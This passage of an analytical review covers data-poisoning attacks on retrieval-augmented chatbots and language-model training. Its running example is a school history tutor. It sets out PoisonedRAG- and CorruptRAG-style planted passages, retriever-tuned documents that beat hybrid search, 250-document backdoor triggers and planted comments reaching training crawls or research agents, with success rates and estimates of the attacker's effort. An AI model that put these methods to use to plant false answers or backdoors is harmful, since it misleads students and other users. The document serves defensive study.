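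The Natural Questions figure comes from a single index of only 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 planted ones, one for each question. Almost half of the passages the retriever returned were planted, many of them for other questions. The MS-MARCO collection was larger, with 9,139 clean passages, and the retriever returned a planted passage for only 66% of the questions. The attack's success rate there was above 60%, so it must have worked nearly every time a planted passage was returned, and most of its failures occurred because the retriever didn't return one.

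Lu and colleagues also ran each test once and make no claim of statistical significance. They report 88% for one model on Natural Questions in their main table, but 71% in a later test with the same stated settings. This 17-point gap is larger than any lead they report over rival attacks. The experiments support the general claim that one well-written passage is often enough, but they can't show which story works best.

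Success rates for the same attack also vary between research groups. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks under common conditions, by default with GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages. Seven aim to produce a particular false answer, and the other six aim to make the system refuse to answer. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions.

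| Attack | In its own paper | Benchmark of Zhang and colleagues | Comparison by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88–97% | 62% | 30–46% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 89–97% | 89% | 47–58% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85–95% | 88% | 73–77% |

Some of the differences have simple causes. Lu and colleagues allowed every attack one passage per question, whereas the PoisonedRAG paper used five. Lu and colleagues suspect that PoisonedRAG's success rate dropped because of the language model, since PaLM 2 is no longer available. That may be only part of the explanation, because Zou and colleagues also got 97% with GPT-4. The groups also used different questions, wrong answers and similarity measures. A single published rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed on any other system, including a school's.

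The benchmark also included passages that simply instruct the model to give a certain answer. These succeeded for 94% of the Natural Questions targets with GPT-4o-mini, but only 65% with a Claude model from early 2025. But the Claude model was no more resistant than GPT-4o to PoisonedRAG's false statements, which misled it on 56% of the questions and GPT-4o on 54%.

### Competition from correct passages

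In the original datasets, most questions have only one or two passages that contain the right answer. Zhang and colleagues built a medium and a large expansion of each of five datasets by adding more correct passages close in meaning to the questions. When they repeated the attacks, the success rates for Natural Questions fell steeply.

| Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
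| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted command | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 20% |

Much of the protection comes from retrieval, where accurate passages can displace planted ones. PoisonedRAG's passages took nearly all of the five retrieval places in the original dataset, about half in the medium expansion and a fifth in the large one. If the school adds two accurate local histories to the mill tutor, and their passages score 0.90 and 0.87, the top two become a true passage at 0.90 and a planted one at 0.88, and the other planted passage drops out.

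Persuasion also matters. In the medium expansion, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG took slightly fewer places than PoisonedRAG but succeeded more than four times as often. On the large expansion of MS-MARCO, it still succeeded for 44% of the questions. Largely the same people built the benchmark and invented CorruptRAG, but the rewritten version also did much better than PoisonedRAG in the comparison by Lu and colleagues.

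The benchmark also tested seven defences. Filters for odd-sounding text made almost no difference on Natural Questions, and only a method that combines filtering with other changes cut the success rate of all seven false-answer attacks to 6% or less.

Zhang and colleagues had tried adding extra correct passages as a defence in their earlier paper. The success rate of a single PoisonedRAG passage fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 95% or more to about 80%. The two papers agree that the defence helps but differ widely on how much. Both also tested it under favourable conditions, because the researchers knew which questions the attacker had chosen and could add correct passages about exactly those. A school doesn't know whether an attacker is targeting the mill, the church or the railway, so it would have to add several accurate passages about every fact in the course.

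Retrieving more passages is an easier defense, but it helps only if the extra passages contain the right answer. In the benchmark, raising the number of retrieved passages (k) from 5 to 30 left most attacks on the original Natural Questions as effective as before, because nearly all the extra passages were irrelevant. On the expanded versions of the dataset, a larger k retrieved more planted passages but also more correct ones, so most attacks did not become more successful. CorruptRAG was an exception, and succeeded more often with a larger k on the medium expansion.

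In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested k together with other design choices. They ran 432 configurations, covering every combination of two datasets, three retrievers, three values of k, three database arrangements, four ways of splitting the documents and two language models. They used a regression to estimate the effect of each choice with the others held constant. Raising k from 2 to 5 increased the probability of retrieving a planted passage by about 9 percentage points. Its effect on the success rate was not among the five largest that the researchers list. Changing the length of passages and the overlap between them made little difference.

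Their arrangements of databases bear on a tutor that draws on several sources. The simplest system had one database, which contained the planted passages. A second system had an additional clean copy of the same documents, and a third had planted passages in both copies. From the regression coefficients, one can work out how the success rate changed:

one poisoned → one poisoned, one clean: −4.4 points

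one poisoned → both poisoned: −4.4 + 6.2 = +1.8 points

A clean copy helped a little, probably because it doubled the number of correct passages competing with the planted text. This benefit disappeared once the planted text was in both copies. Repeating the poison strengthened it by less than two points on average compared with a single poisoned database, although the paper emphasises this effect. The more useful finding for an operator is that a second source protects only as long as it does not contain the same false text, as a mirror that copied the bad edit would.

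These effects are small compared with those of the benchmark's expansions because Pereira and colleagues added a second copy of existing documents, whereas the expansions added new passages with the right answer. This suggests that a school gains more from another textbook that covers the same facts than from a backup of the one it has, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

### Word matching, embeddings and graphs

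Some retrievers use *BM25* instead of embeddings. This older method, which many search engines still use, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Pereira and colleagues found that BM25 was the most vulnerable of the retrievers they tested. Replacing it with an embedding retriever lowered the attack's success rate by about 7 points, and a retriever that follows links between related documents lowered it by 14. The planted passages in that study opened with a sentence that contained the question itself, which raises a passage's BM25 score.

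Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. He tested *hybrid retrieval*, which adds a BM25 score to an embedding score:

score = α · v + (1 − α) · b

In this formula, v is the similarity of the embeddings and b is the BM25 score, both scaled between 0 and 1, and α sets the balance between them. Thornton's attack plants two documents meant to work together. One looks harmless and connects ordinary subjects with the target, while the other contains harmful instructions, such as how to bypass a login check. A program adjusts the wording of both until their embeddings are close to those of the intended questions.

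On 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, pure embedding search returned both documents in the top five for 19 of 50 attacks. Hybrid retrieval did so for none, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The program had optimised the embeddings without considering words shared with the query, so the BM25 part of the score lowered the documents' ranking.

Thornton then let the program optimise for both parts of the score, and hybrid retrieval returned both documents in all 25 trials. He reports a success rate of only 20% to 44% for this attack because he also requires the documents to stay hidden, which means coming up for fewer than 30% of harmless questions. By that standard, the original attack on pure embedding search succeeded in 6% of trials, not the 38% he uses for comparison.

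An attacker who prepared for hybrid retrieval therefore did better than one who attacked the plain system. The improved attack ran on a sample of only 2,000 documents, which makes retrieval easier, so the two results are not strictly comparable. But they don't show that hybrid retrieval hinders an attacker who expects it. Thornton recommends an α of 0.5 or less, although the improved attack succeeded most often at 0.3 and least often at 0.7.

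The requirement to stay hidden also affects Thornton's results for Wikipedia articles. In 25 attacks on a sample of these articles, every system returned both planted documents every time. Thornton still records a success rate of 0%, because the documents also came up for at least 92% of harmless questions on average. This would make the attack easier to notice, but it would not protect a student who asked the targeted question before anyone noticed, and other students might see the planted text too.

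Together, the two studies suggest that adding BM25 stops planted passages tuned only to an embedding model. Passages that repeat the question should score well under both BM25 and the embedding model. PoisonedRAG's passages repeat the question by design, as do those that Pereira and colleagues used.

Thornton also tested whether an attack prepared for one collection works on another, using 156,777 documents from a network security company. Attack documents optimised for other collections were retrieved in none of the three scenarios. When he optimised new ones with the company system's own embedding model, they ranked first or second in all three. Three scenarios are very few, and the cause of the failure is unclear because both the collection and the embedding model had changed. The failure also seems specific to text tuned to one particular model. PoisonedRAG's simpler passages, made without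 knowledge of the retriever, succeeded for 95% to 97% of the Natural Questions targets with three retrievers.

GraphRAG, a form of *graph-based retrieval*, is a bigger change of design. A language model extracts people, places and the relations between them from the documents and joins them into a network of facts. The system then answers from parts of this network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *KEPo* that earlier poisoning attacks were much weaker against GraphRAG, with success rates down by as much as 80%. A planted claim tended to form a small cluster with few links to the facts around the question.

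Chen and colleagues then designed an attack for this kind of system. The attack uses an invented chain of events that leads from the true fact to the false one, so that the network connects them and the false fact looks like the latest development. They report that it clearly outperformed the older attacks. GraphRAG would give a school some protection from poison written for ordinary retrieval systems, at least until attackers adapt.

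### What the test conditions mean for a course tutor

The attackers in these experiments know the question they are targeting, usually word for word. But a student might word it differently, asking when the mill opened, how old it is or whether it is older than the railway. CorruptRAG still usually worked when Zhang and colleagues had a language model rephrase the questions. Its success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 91% for the fixed template and from 95% to 90% for the rewritten version. On MS-MARCO, rates fell further but stayed above 70%. Course questions are also easy to predict from exercises and past exam papers, and some students paste the homework question into the tutor.

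Conversation makes the attacker's task harder. A student may ask about the town's industries, then about the mill, and finally "and when did it open?" The tutor has to turn this last message into a full question before it can search. Zhang and colleagues simulated such conversations in their benchmark and found that the attacks succeeded less often, because the rewritten question matched the planted passage less closely. Those attacks were not designed for conversations, however, so a better-prepared attacker might succeed more often.

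The experiments also place the poison in the collection as a finished passage. Zou and colleagues argue that this is realistic because an attacker could edit Wikipedia, and they cite Carlini and colleagues' figure of 6.5%. If one edit to an average article has that chance of reaching a snapshot, and the passage then works for 90% of questions, the chance of success for one attempt is

0.065 × 0.90 ≈ 0.06

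or about 6%. Even this is generous to the attacker. Zou and colleagues' planted texts were each about 30 words long plus the question, and nothing else shared their passage. Somebody who edits a wiki article can't choose where the software will cut it. In a passage of 512 characters, such as the Moodle tutor uses for science, 30 false words might share the space with 50 ordinary ones and match the question less closely. A sentence that repeats a likely exam question would also look odd to a Wikipedia editor.

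An insider, or someone whose handout a teacher uploads, controls the whole text and can write every passage to match a question. The rates measured in the laboratory apply better to these attackers than to a Wikipedia vandal.

Once planted, a text is more likely to be retrieved from a small collection. The Moodle tutor retrieves ten passages, which is a twelfth of its knowledge base if that holds a single chapter of 120 passages. Almost any planted text about the mill would be included, along with most of the textbook's own passages about it. The outcome would then depend on which account the model uses in its answer, as in the single-passage experiments. A textbook may state a date only once or twice, so the amount of competing text would be closer to that in the original datasets than in the expanded ones.

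The model's own knowledge could also work against a false passage, since many benchmark questions concern well-known people and events. *One Shot Dominance* names that knowledge as one of the obstacles its attack must overcome. A model's training data probably contains nothing about a small town's mill, so its answer would depend on the passages alone. The published success rates may therefore underestimate how often an attack would succeed on local history and other obscure subjects, but none of these experiments compared obscure facts with famous ones.

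Most of the tests use models from 2023 to 2025, and it is hard to predict how newer ones would behave. Thornton gave planted documents to five models, including some from 2026, in 15 scenarios each. GPT-5.3 produced the harmful instructions in 7 scenarios and Llama 4 in 14. In the experiments of Pereira and colleagues, however, a Llama 4 model was the more cautious of the two tested, and the attack success rate was 17 points higher with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The two studies measured different things. Thornton's attacks involve requests for help breaking into computer systems, which developers train models to refuse, but a model has no reason to refuse a request for the year a mill opened.

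The targeted questions also have short answers that a program can check. Even HotpotQA's questions, which require several facts, have answers such as a name or a date. Such questions suit a tutor that helps with revision quizzes, but many students ask for an explanation, such as why the mill closed or how its wheel drove the stones. The model then combines several passages into a few paragraphs, and a planted passage might change one cause in an otherwise correct account. Counting such errors would require someone who knows the subject to read each answer. The published success rates don't include these errors, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often a poisoned tutor would give a subtly wrong explanation.

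## Experiments on models trained on false text

The retrieval experiments do not change the language model itself. An attacker who poisons the training data instead must get text past the developer's filters, supply enough of it to affect a model trained on billions of other words, and make the effect last through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Most experiments test only one or two of these steps.

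### From a web comment to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a model's training data. Comment sections appear on all sorts of sites, and an attacker who uses them doesn't have to buy an expired domain or time an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

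P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The measured values multiply to about 0.13%, or 13 comments for every 10,000 randomly chosen pages on which the attacker tries to post. The paper's introduction instead gives 0.15%.

The 0.034 comes from 181,857 pages that Common Crawl collected in December 2025, 3.4% of which had comments. Some of those pages may not accept comments from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. If the same proportion applied to the 3.4%, an attacker without accounts would have a chance of about 0.03%. Registering accounts would raise that chance, while sites that block automated posting would lower it.

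The second factor, 0.719, is the share of planted comments that remained after a standard extraction program stripped menus, buttons and code from the pages to leave plain text. To avoid posting on real sites, Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in the saved pages with planted ones, which were written as a question and answer and averaged 37.5 words.

The 0.055 is the combined effect of three filters from Dolma 3, an open training collection:

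0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

Simple rules, such as blocklists and limits on length and repetition, let through 28.8% of the pages with planted comments. A language filter kept the 40.4% of those that it classified as English, and a program that scores quality passed 47.1% of the remainder, leaving about 5.5% overall. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, a difference the researchers considered insignificant. Using a language model to reword the comments over several rounds to suit the filters didn't significantly raise survival either. The filters work on whole pages, so a comment passes or fails largely with the article above it, and most planted comments are stopped mainly because the filters discard most pages.

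Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. To reach that level, however, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that takes comments. A more useful measure is how many pages an attacker would have to try in order to plant a given number of documents. Planting 250 documents, a number discussed below, would take about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013), or about 6,300 if the attacker first picked out pages with working comment sections. Both figures depend on one open set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones.

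Advertisements failed as a way to get text into Common Crawl through other people's pages, because the crawl saves a page's code without running it. That code contains only an empty slot, which a reader's browser fills later. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million slots. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser so that the slots would fill. About 76% of the slots showed the advertisement in a separate frame that the surrounding page can't read. Where text appeared in the page itself, it consisted of automatic topic links or stray code. The test left out sponsored articles, which a site's owner publishes as ordinary text.

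Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to pages with planted text, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, trigger phrases for harmful answers in 6.7%, and plain claims that one company was better than another in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore probably remove a secret code phrase from a page about the town mill but leave a sentence that gives the mill's opening year as 1864.

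### How planted comments change a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models from scratch on web text that contained planted claims, for example that Boeing is better than Airbus. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion *parameters*, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The researchers compared pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they favoured, and counted how often a model gave the higher probability to the sentence with the planted preference. Models trained on clean text did so in 52% to 55% of cases. The table gives the increase over this baseline in percentage points, before and after *instruction tuning*, the further training on example conversations that turns a raw model into an assistant.

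| Parameters | 0.001%, before | 0.01%, before | 0.1%, before | 0.001%, after | 0.01%, after | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

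Tuning on conversations that contained no planted text weakened the effect, most of all in the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The planted claims in the table were laid out like a chat, a format that a filter could easily spot. Claims without chat labels shifted the largest raw model by 18.2 points, but tuning removed that effect entirely.

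Students use tuned models, so the last three columns matter more for a tutor. Commercial assistants are also much larger than these models, and the effect on them would be smaller still if the trend continued, but that is a long extrapolation from five small models and one tuning recipe.

The figures before tuning suggest that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the data. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the training data included about 260,000 planted tokens for the smallest model at 0.01% and about 520,000 for the largest at 0.001%. The shares differ by a factor of ten, but the shifts were similar, at 9.5 and 11.2 points. With ten times as much planted text for each model, the shifts were 18.6 and 18.7 points.

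### Why 250 documents can plant a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern with a different attack and larger models. They planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. In the poisoned documents, gibberish followed the phrase, and a successfully poisoned model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

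The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each one's training data. They measured the effect by *perplexity*, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and an increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled output. Planting 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while planting 100 did not work. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model.

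Souly and colleagues got similar results with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. In *fine-tuning* (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset), the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the instruction and safety training that commercial models receive.

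These results don't show that 250 documents can change a model's belief when the rest of its training text often supports that belief. (Researchers use *belief* for a model's tendency to give one statement a higher probability than a competing one.) The trigger phrase is rare or absent in ordinary text, so the model learns what follows it almost entirely from the planted documents, and adding clean text doesn't contradict them. But if 250 documents name Berlin as the capital of France, they compete with every page that names Paris, and a larger training set contains more pages that name Paris.

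The planted documents were also long, averaging 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. A comment like those Graf and colleagues planted has roughly 50 tokens, so it would take more than 8,000 comments to supply as much text. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try more than 6 million pages, instead of the 190,000 needed for 250 comments. Graf and colleagues use 250 documents as the target for a comment campaign, which may make such a campaign look much easier than it is.

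*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested how further training on a mix of true and false statements affects what models had already learned. The statements covered 52 subjects, mostly well-established facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were.

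False statements therefore had little effect while true ones heavily outnumbered them. But the total amount of training stayed the same, so adding false statements meant removing true ones, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of false statements from that of their share. Churina and colleagues also found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which counts against the idea that familiarity protects a fact. A better test would keep the false documents at 250 and vary the number of true ones. It could include obscure facts like the mill's opening year, where there is hardly any competing text and an attacker might need fewer than 250 documents.

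### Animal-welfare edits on Wikipedia

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 advocacy edits that the Pro-Animal Wikipedians made to 115 Wikipedia articles. These volunteers add referenced material on animal welfare to articles about fast-food chains, politicians and other subjects. The edits follow Wikipedia's rules and have survived editorial review.

The study used *data attribution*, which estimates how much each training text contributes to a model's output. One method, TrackStar, calculates how a model's weights would have to change to make a given text more probable. A text scores high for a question if the changes calculated for the two are in similar directions. The researchers paired each of 36 animal-welfare sections with another section from the same article, for example on a company's history. They scored all 72 with Llama 3.1 8B, an open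 model with 8 billion parameters. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the animal-welfare sections took 68% of the top five places, against the 50% expected by chance. For 90 other questions about the same companies and people, they took 52%.

The 68% is less impressive than it looks because a section on battery cages should match a question about battery cages better than a section on company history does, whoever wrote it. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they had no animal-welfare text by other writers for comparison. The method also ranked the 72 sections only against one another, so the result doesn't show how much those sections matter relative to the rest of a model's training data.

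The second method, MAGIC, estimates how a model's predictions would change if one document were missing from its training. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on 118 of the group's sections and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, in five different random orders. In every run, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare questions all came from the group. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten did. Edits with concrete details, such as a supermarket's commitment to cage-free eggs by 2027, tended to rank higher than short statements of a politician's position. This method comes closer to measuring cause and effect, but it has the same problem with topics, and one group's edits don't make up half of any real training set.

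In the fine-tuning test, the researchers trained one small model on the group's sections and another on the unrelated passages. The model trained on the group's sections was 32% better at predicting animal-welfare text, with a perplexity of 8.4 against 12.4. The other model was 29% better on the unrelated text. The abstract describes the animal-welfare text as held out from training, but according to the methods section, the researchers tested both models on the texts used for training. If so, the result shows mainly that a model predicts text better after training on it.

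All three tests measure prediction, and none measures what a chatbot would answer. Brazilek and colleagues still argue that the edits have already shaped the largest commercial models, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and because news reports and press releases repeat much of the same information. But that repetition also weakens their argument, since a model could have learned the information without the edits. Brazilek and colleagues disclose affiliations with animal-welfare research organisations, and Gnauck is a member of the group whose edits they studied.

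### False claims in written answers and decisions

Alber and colleagues tested for harm more directly by planting false medical articles in the Pile, a collection of training text. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US patient-safety agency, describes the work, which was published in *Nature Medicine*. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The practical significance of this increase depends on how often the clean model produced harmful content.

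Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation without Triggers* that Alber and colleagues had clinicians judge the models' passages under blinded conditions. This is closer to a reader's experience than a comparison of probabilities. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a medical review, describes what appears to be the same study and reports that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. A developer who looked only at those scores could miss the poisoning.

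Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a false answer also leads to wrong decisions. They trained eight existing models on text that repeated false capitals for some countries, and trained matched control models on the true ones. A fixed rule then chose a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was among four named cities.

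In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the poisoned models preferred the false one in 96% to 100% of cases. But the rule chose the false capital in only 3% to 21% of games, an increase of 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the controls. It also chose other wrong cities more often, so total accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. The rule's choice sometimes changed to the false capital even when the model's direct answer was still correct. In a test with half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

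Retraining on the true capitals corrected the models' direct answers but not always their decisions. In one experiment, the corrected models preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than random choice. Control models given the same correction reached 88.4%. In another experiment, where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The 10.8% result comes from three runs, all with Qwen models, so it may be unusual.

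Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, but only 24 of them were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a Qwen model on 100 passages from these posts mixed with other text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model claimed there had been arson arrests. It did so in 3 answers after training on corrected posts and in 1 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 false answers were to questions that didn't mention arson.

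Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, so a check for the false number would have missed more than half of them. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that referred to "arrests for arson" produced the false claim in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct count of 24. Passages that correctly described charges never produced it, even when they gave the inflated count of 183. If a poisoned source claims that the mill's owner burned it down in 1864, an operator who tests the model only for the date could miss the accusation of arson.

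### Differences between the designs

The planted text makes up very different shares of the training data in these studies, and the researchers measured different outcomes.

| Study | Planted text | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | Gibberish after a trigger |
| Alber and colleagues | 0.001% of tokens | Medical harm in written passages |
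| Graf and colleagues | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Which of two sentences is more probable |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | 1.76% of tokens | False claims in written answers |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | about 35% of tokens in two of the models | Preferred answers and decisions |
| Churina and colleagues | 10% to 100% of statements | Preferred and written answers |
| Brazilek and colleagues, MAGIC | 50% of documents | Influence on predictions |

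Only the studies in the first three rows used amounts of false text that an outsider could plausibly get into a large web collection, and only Graf and colleagues traced how the text would get there. The higher shares are more relevant to fine-tuning on a small collection. If a school fine-tuned a model on its own course materials, a few poisoned handouts could easily make up 1% or 2% of the text.

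The outcomes measured in these experiments aren't interchangeable either. A model can give a false sentence a higher probability than a true one and still write something else when a student asks an open question. In some of the capital experiments, models wrote the false capital even though they gave the true one a higher probability. The 19-point shift in Graf and colleagues' largest raw model therefore can't be used to calculate how many wrong answers a tutor would give.

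Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether correct text in the prompt, which a retriever might supply, can counteract training on false text. When they added the correct legal distinctions, the claim of arson arrests disappeared from all 12 answers by the models trained on the false posts, although three answers still gave the wrong number of charges. A good textbook passage may therefore protect students from much of what a model learned from false text, if the retriever finds it.

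## Cases from AI search and chatbots in public use

In the bushfire experiment, correct text in the prompt cancelled most of what a model had learned from false posts. Public chatbots often get such text by searching the web before they answer. But anyone can publish on the web, and the only page that matches an obscure question may be false. Reporters and security researchers have seen this happen in live systems, under much less controlled conditions than in a laboratory.

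### The BBC's hot-dog test

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, followed up a search specialist's tip that a single blog post could change what chatbots tell people. As he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he wrote an article for his own little-visited website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, ahead of some real colleagues who had given permission and some invented ones. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, he credited himself with 7.5 hot dogs at a fictitious South Dakota championship.

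Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. It appeared in Google's Gemini app, in almost the same words as the page, and in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Gizmodo's reporter thought Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page, and a single test can't show which.

A day is too short to train and release a new model, so the systems must have found the page by searching. Google's figures showed practically no searches for the subject before the test, and probably no other page ranked journalists by hot-dog eating. Germain's page therefore faced none of the competition from correct passages that weakened attacks in the laboratory. An attacker could find it almost as easy to control the answer to a question about the year a small town's mill opened.

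Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo later asked Google a similar question, the overview no longer named him and stated that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first gave a ranking it labelled hypothetical. When pressed for real data, it mentioned Germain's title and dismissed it as misinformation. The companies may have corrected these answers, but the news coverage could have had the same effect, because a search now returned several pages explaining the hoax.

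Germain had also published a page about traffic police who were supposedly excellent at hula-hooping. During his Scientific American interview, after the companies had replied to him, the interviewer typed the subject into Google. The overview described two of his invented officers, including their cities and routines. Any changes the companies had made by then did not stop Google from repeating claims from this page.

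Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title from Germain with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He attributed this mainly to other pages that by then connected his name with hot dogs, including his BBC article, which called the claim false. If he is right, a correction can strengthen the link between a name and a false claim in search results. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but it suggests that the first false page on a subject has an advantage over the second.

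Germain also found more serious examples. A cannabis sweets maker had got an AI system to describe its products as free from side effects, and answers about hair-transplant clinics and gold retirement accounts came straight from company press releases. As with advocacy edits on Wikipedia, a press release counts as poisoning only if the company wrote it to steer AI answers.

### Google's change of policy

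In May 2026 Google extended its definition of spam in web search to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The sentence defining spam had not mentioned AI before, according to Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May and points out that it applies existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones.

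The policy gives Google clear grounds for excluding a page like Germain's from its results. But Google has to recognise the page as spam first, and his reached users in less than a day. An invented ranking on a personal website also looks much like a harmless joke. Google has not published figures showing whether manipulated answers became rarer after May.

### Short comments and research agents

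Germain had to create a page and hope that search would find it. An attacker can avoid that uncertainty by adding a comment to a page that AI systems already use. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this approach at Cornell Tech in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. *Deep-research agents* are programs that break a question into many web searches and write a cited report from the results.

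The team used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a cable contract, choosing antivirus software and finding brunch. They first ran three openly available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, without any interference and recorded which pages came up. Pages that ordinary users can write on, mostly Reddit threads, made up 17% to 23% of the results. For each such page u they calculated

recurrence(u) = number of questions for which the agent retrieved u / number of questions on the topic

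For every agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that appeared for two or more questions. One product-comparison video on YouTube appeared for 11 questions. An attacker who altered such a page would not need to know how users word their questions.

For each agent and topic, the researchers then added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the user-written page retrieved most often. Their software inserted the words into the search results before the agent received them, so nothing was posted online. In one run, 12 words about an invented restaurant were enough for Co-STORM to call it "highly recommended" for Mexican food near Austin and cite the Reddit thread as its source.

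The share of reports that named the invented product or business depends on two steps:

P(named) = P(page returned) × P(named, given that the page was returned)

| Agent | Altered page returned | Named, when the page was returned | Named, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as a share of the generated reports, but those figures come from the middle column. Someone who asked one of these questions would have seen the invented name in 22% to 37% of reports.

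Even these lower figures depend on a well-placed comment. The agents saw only the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows for each page, and the researchers' software added the planted words to that extract every time. The extract would often leave out a real comment at the bottom of a long thread. The researchers also chose target pages from the agents' search records, whereas an outsider would have to guess them from ordinary searches. The researchers did not measure how long moderators would leave such comments in place.

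A second experiment removed the first of these advantages. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, on three pages per topic. The planted text made up at most about 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

Results also varied by topic. When the altered page came up, Co-STORM recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in 67% of reports, and STORM did so in 100%. For an invented cryptocurrency, the figures were 30% for Co-STORM and zero for STORM. Zhang and colleagues suspect that language models are less likely to recommend unknown cryptocurrencies, but each topic had too few questions to confirm this. For two food-supplement topics, user-written pages rarely recurred, so the attack had few chances to work.

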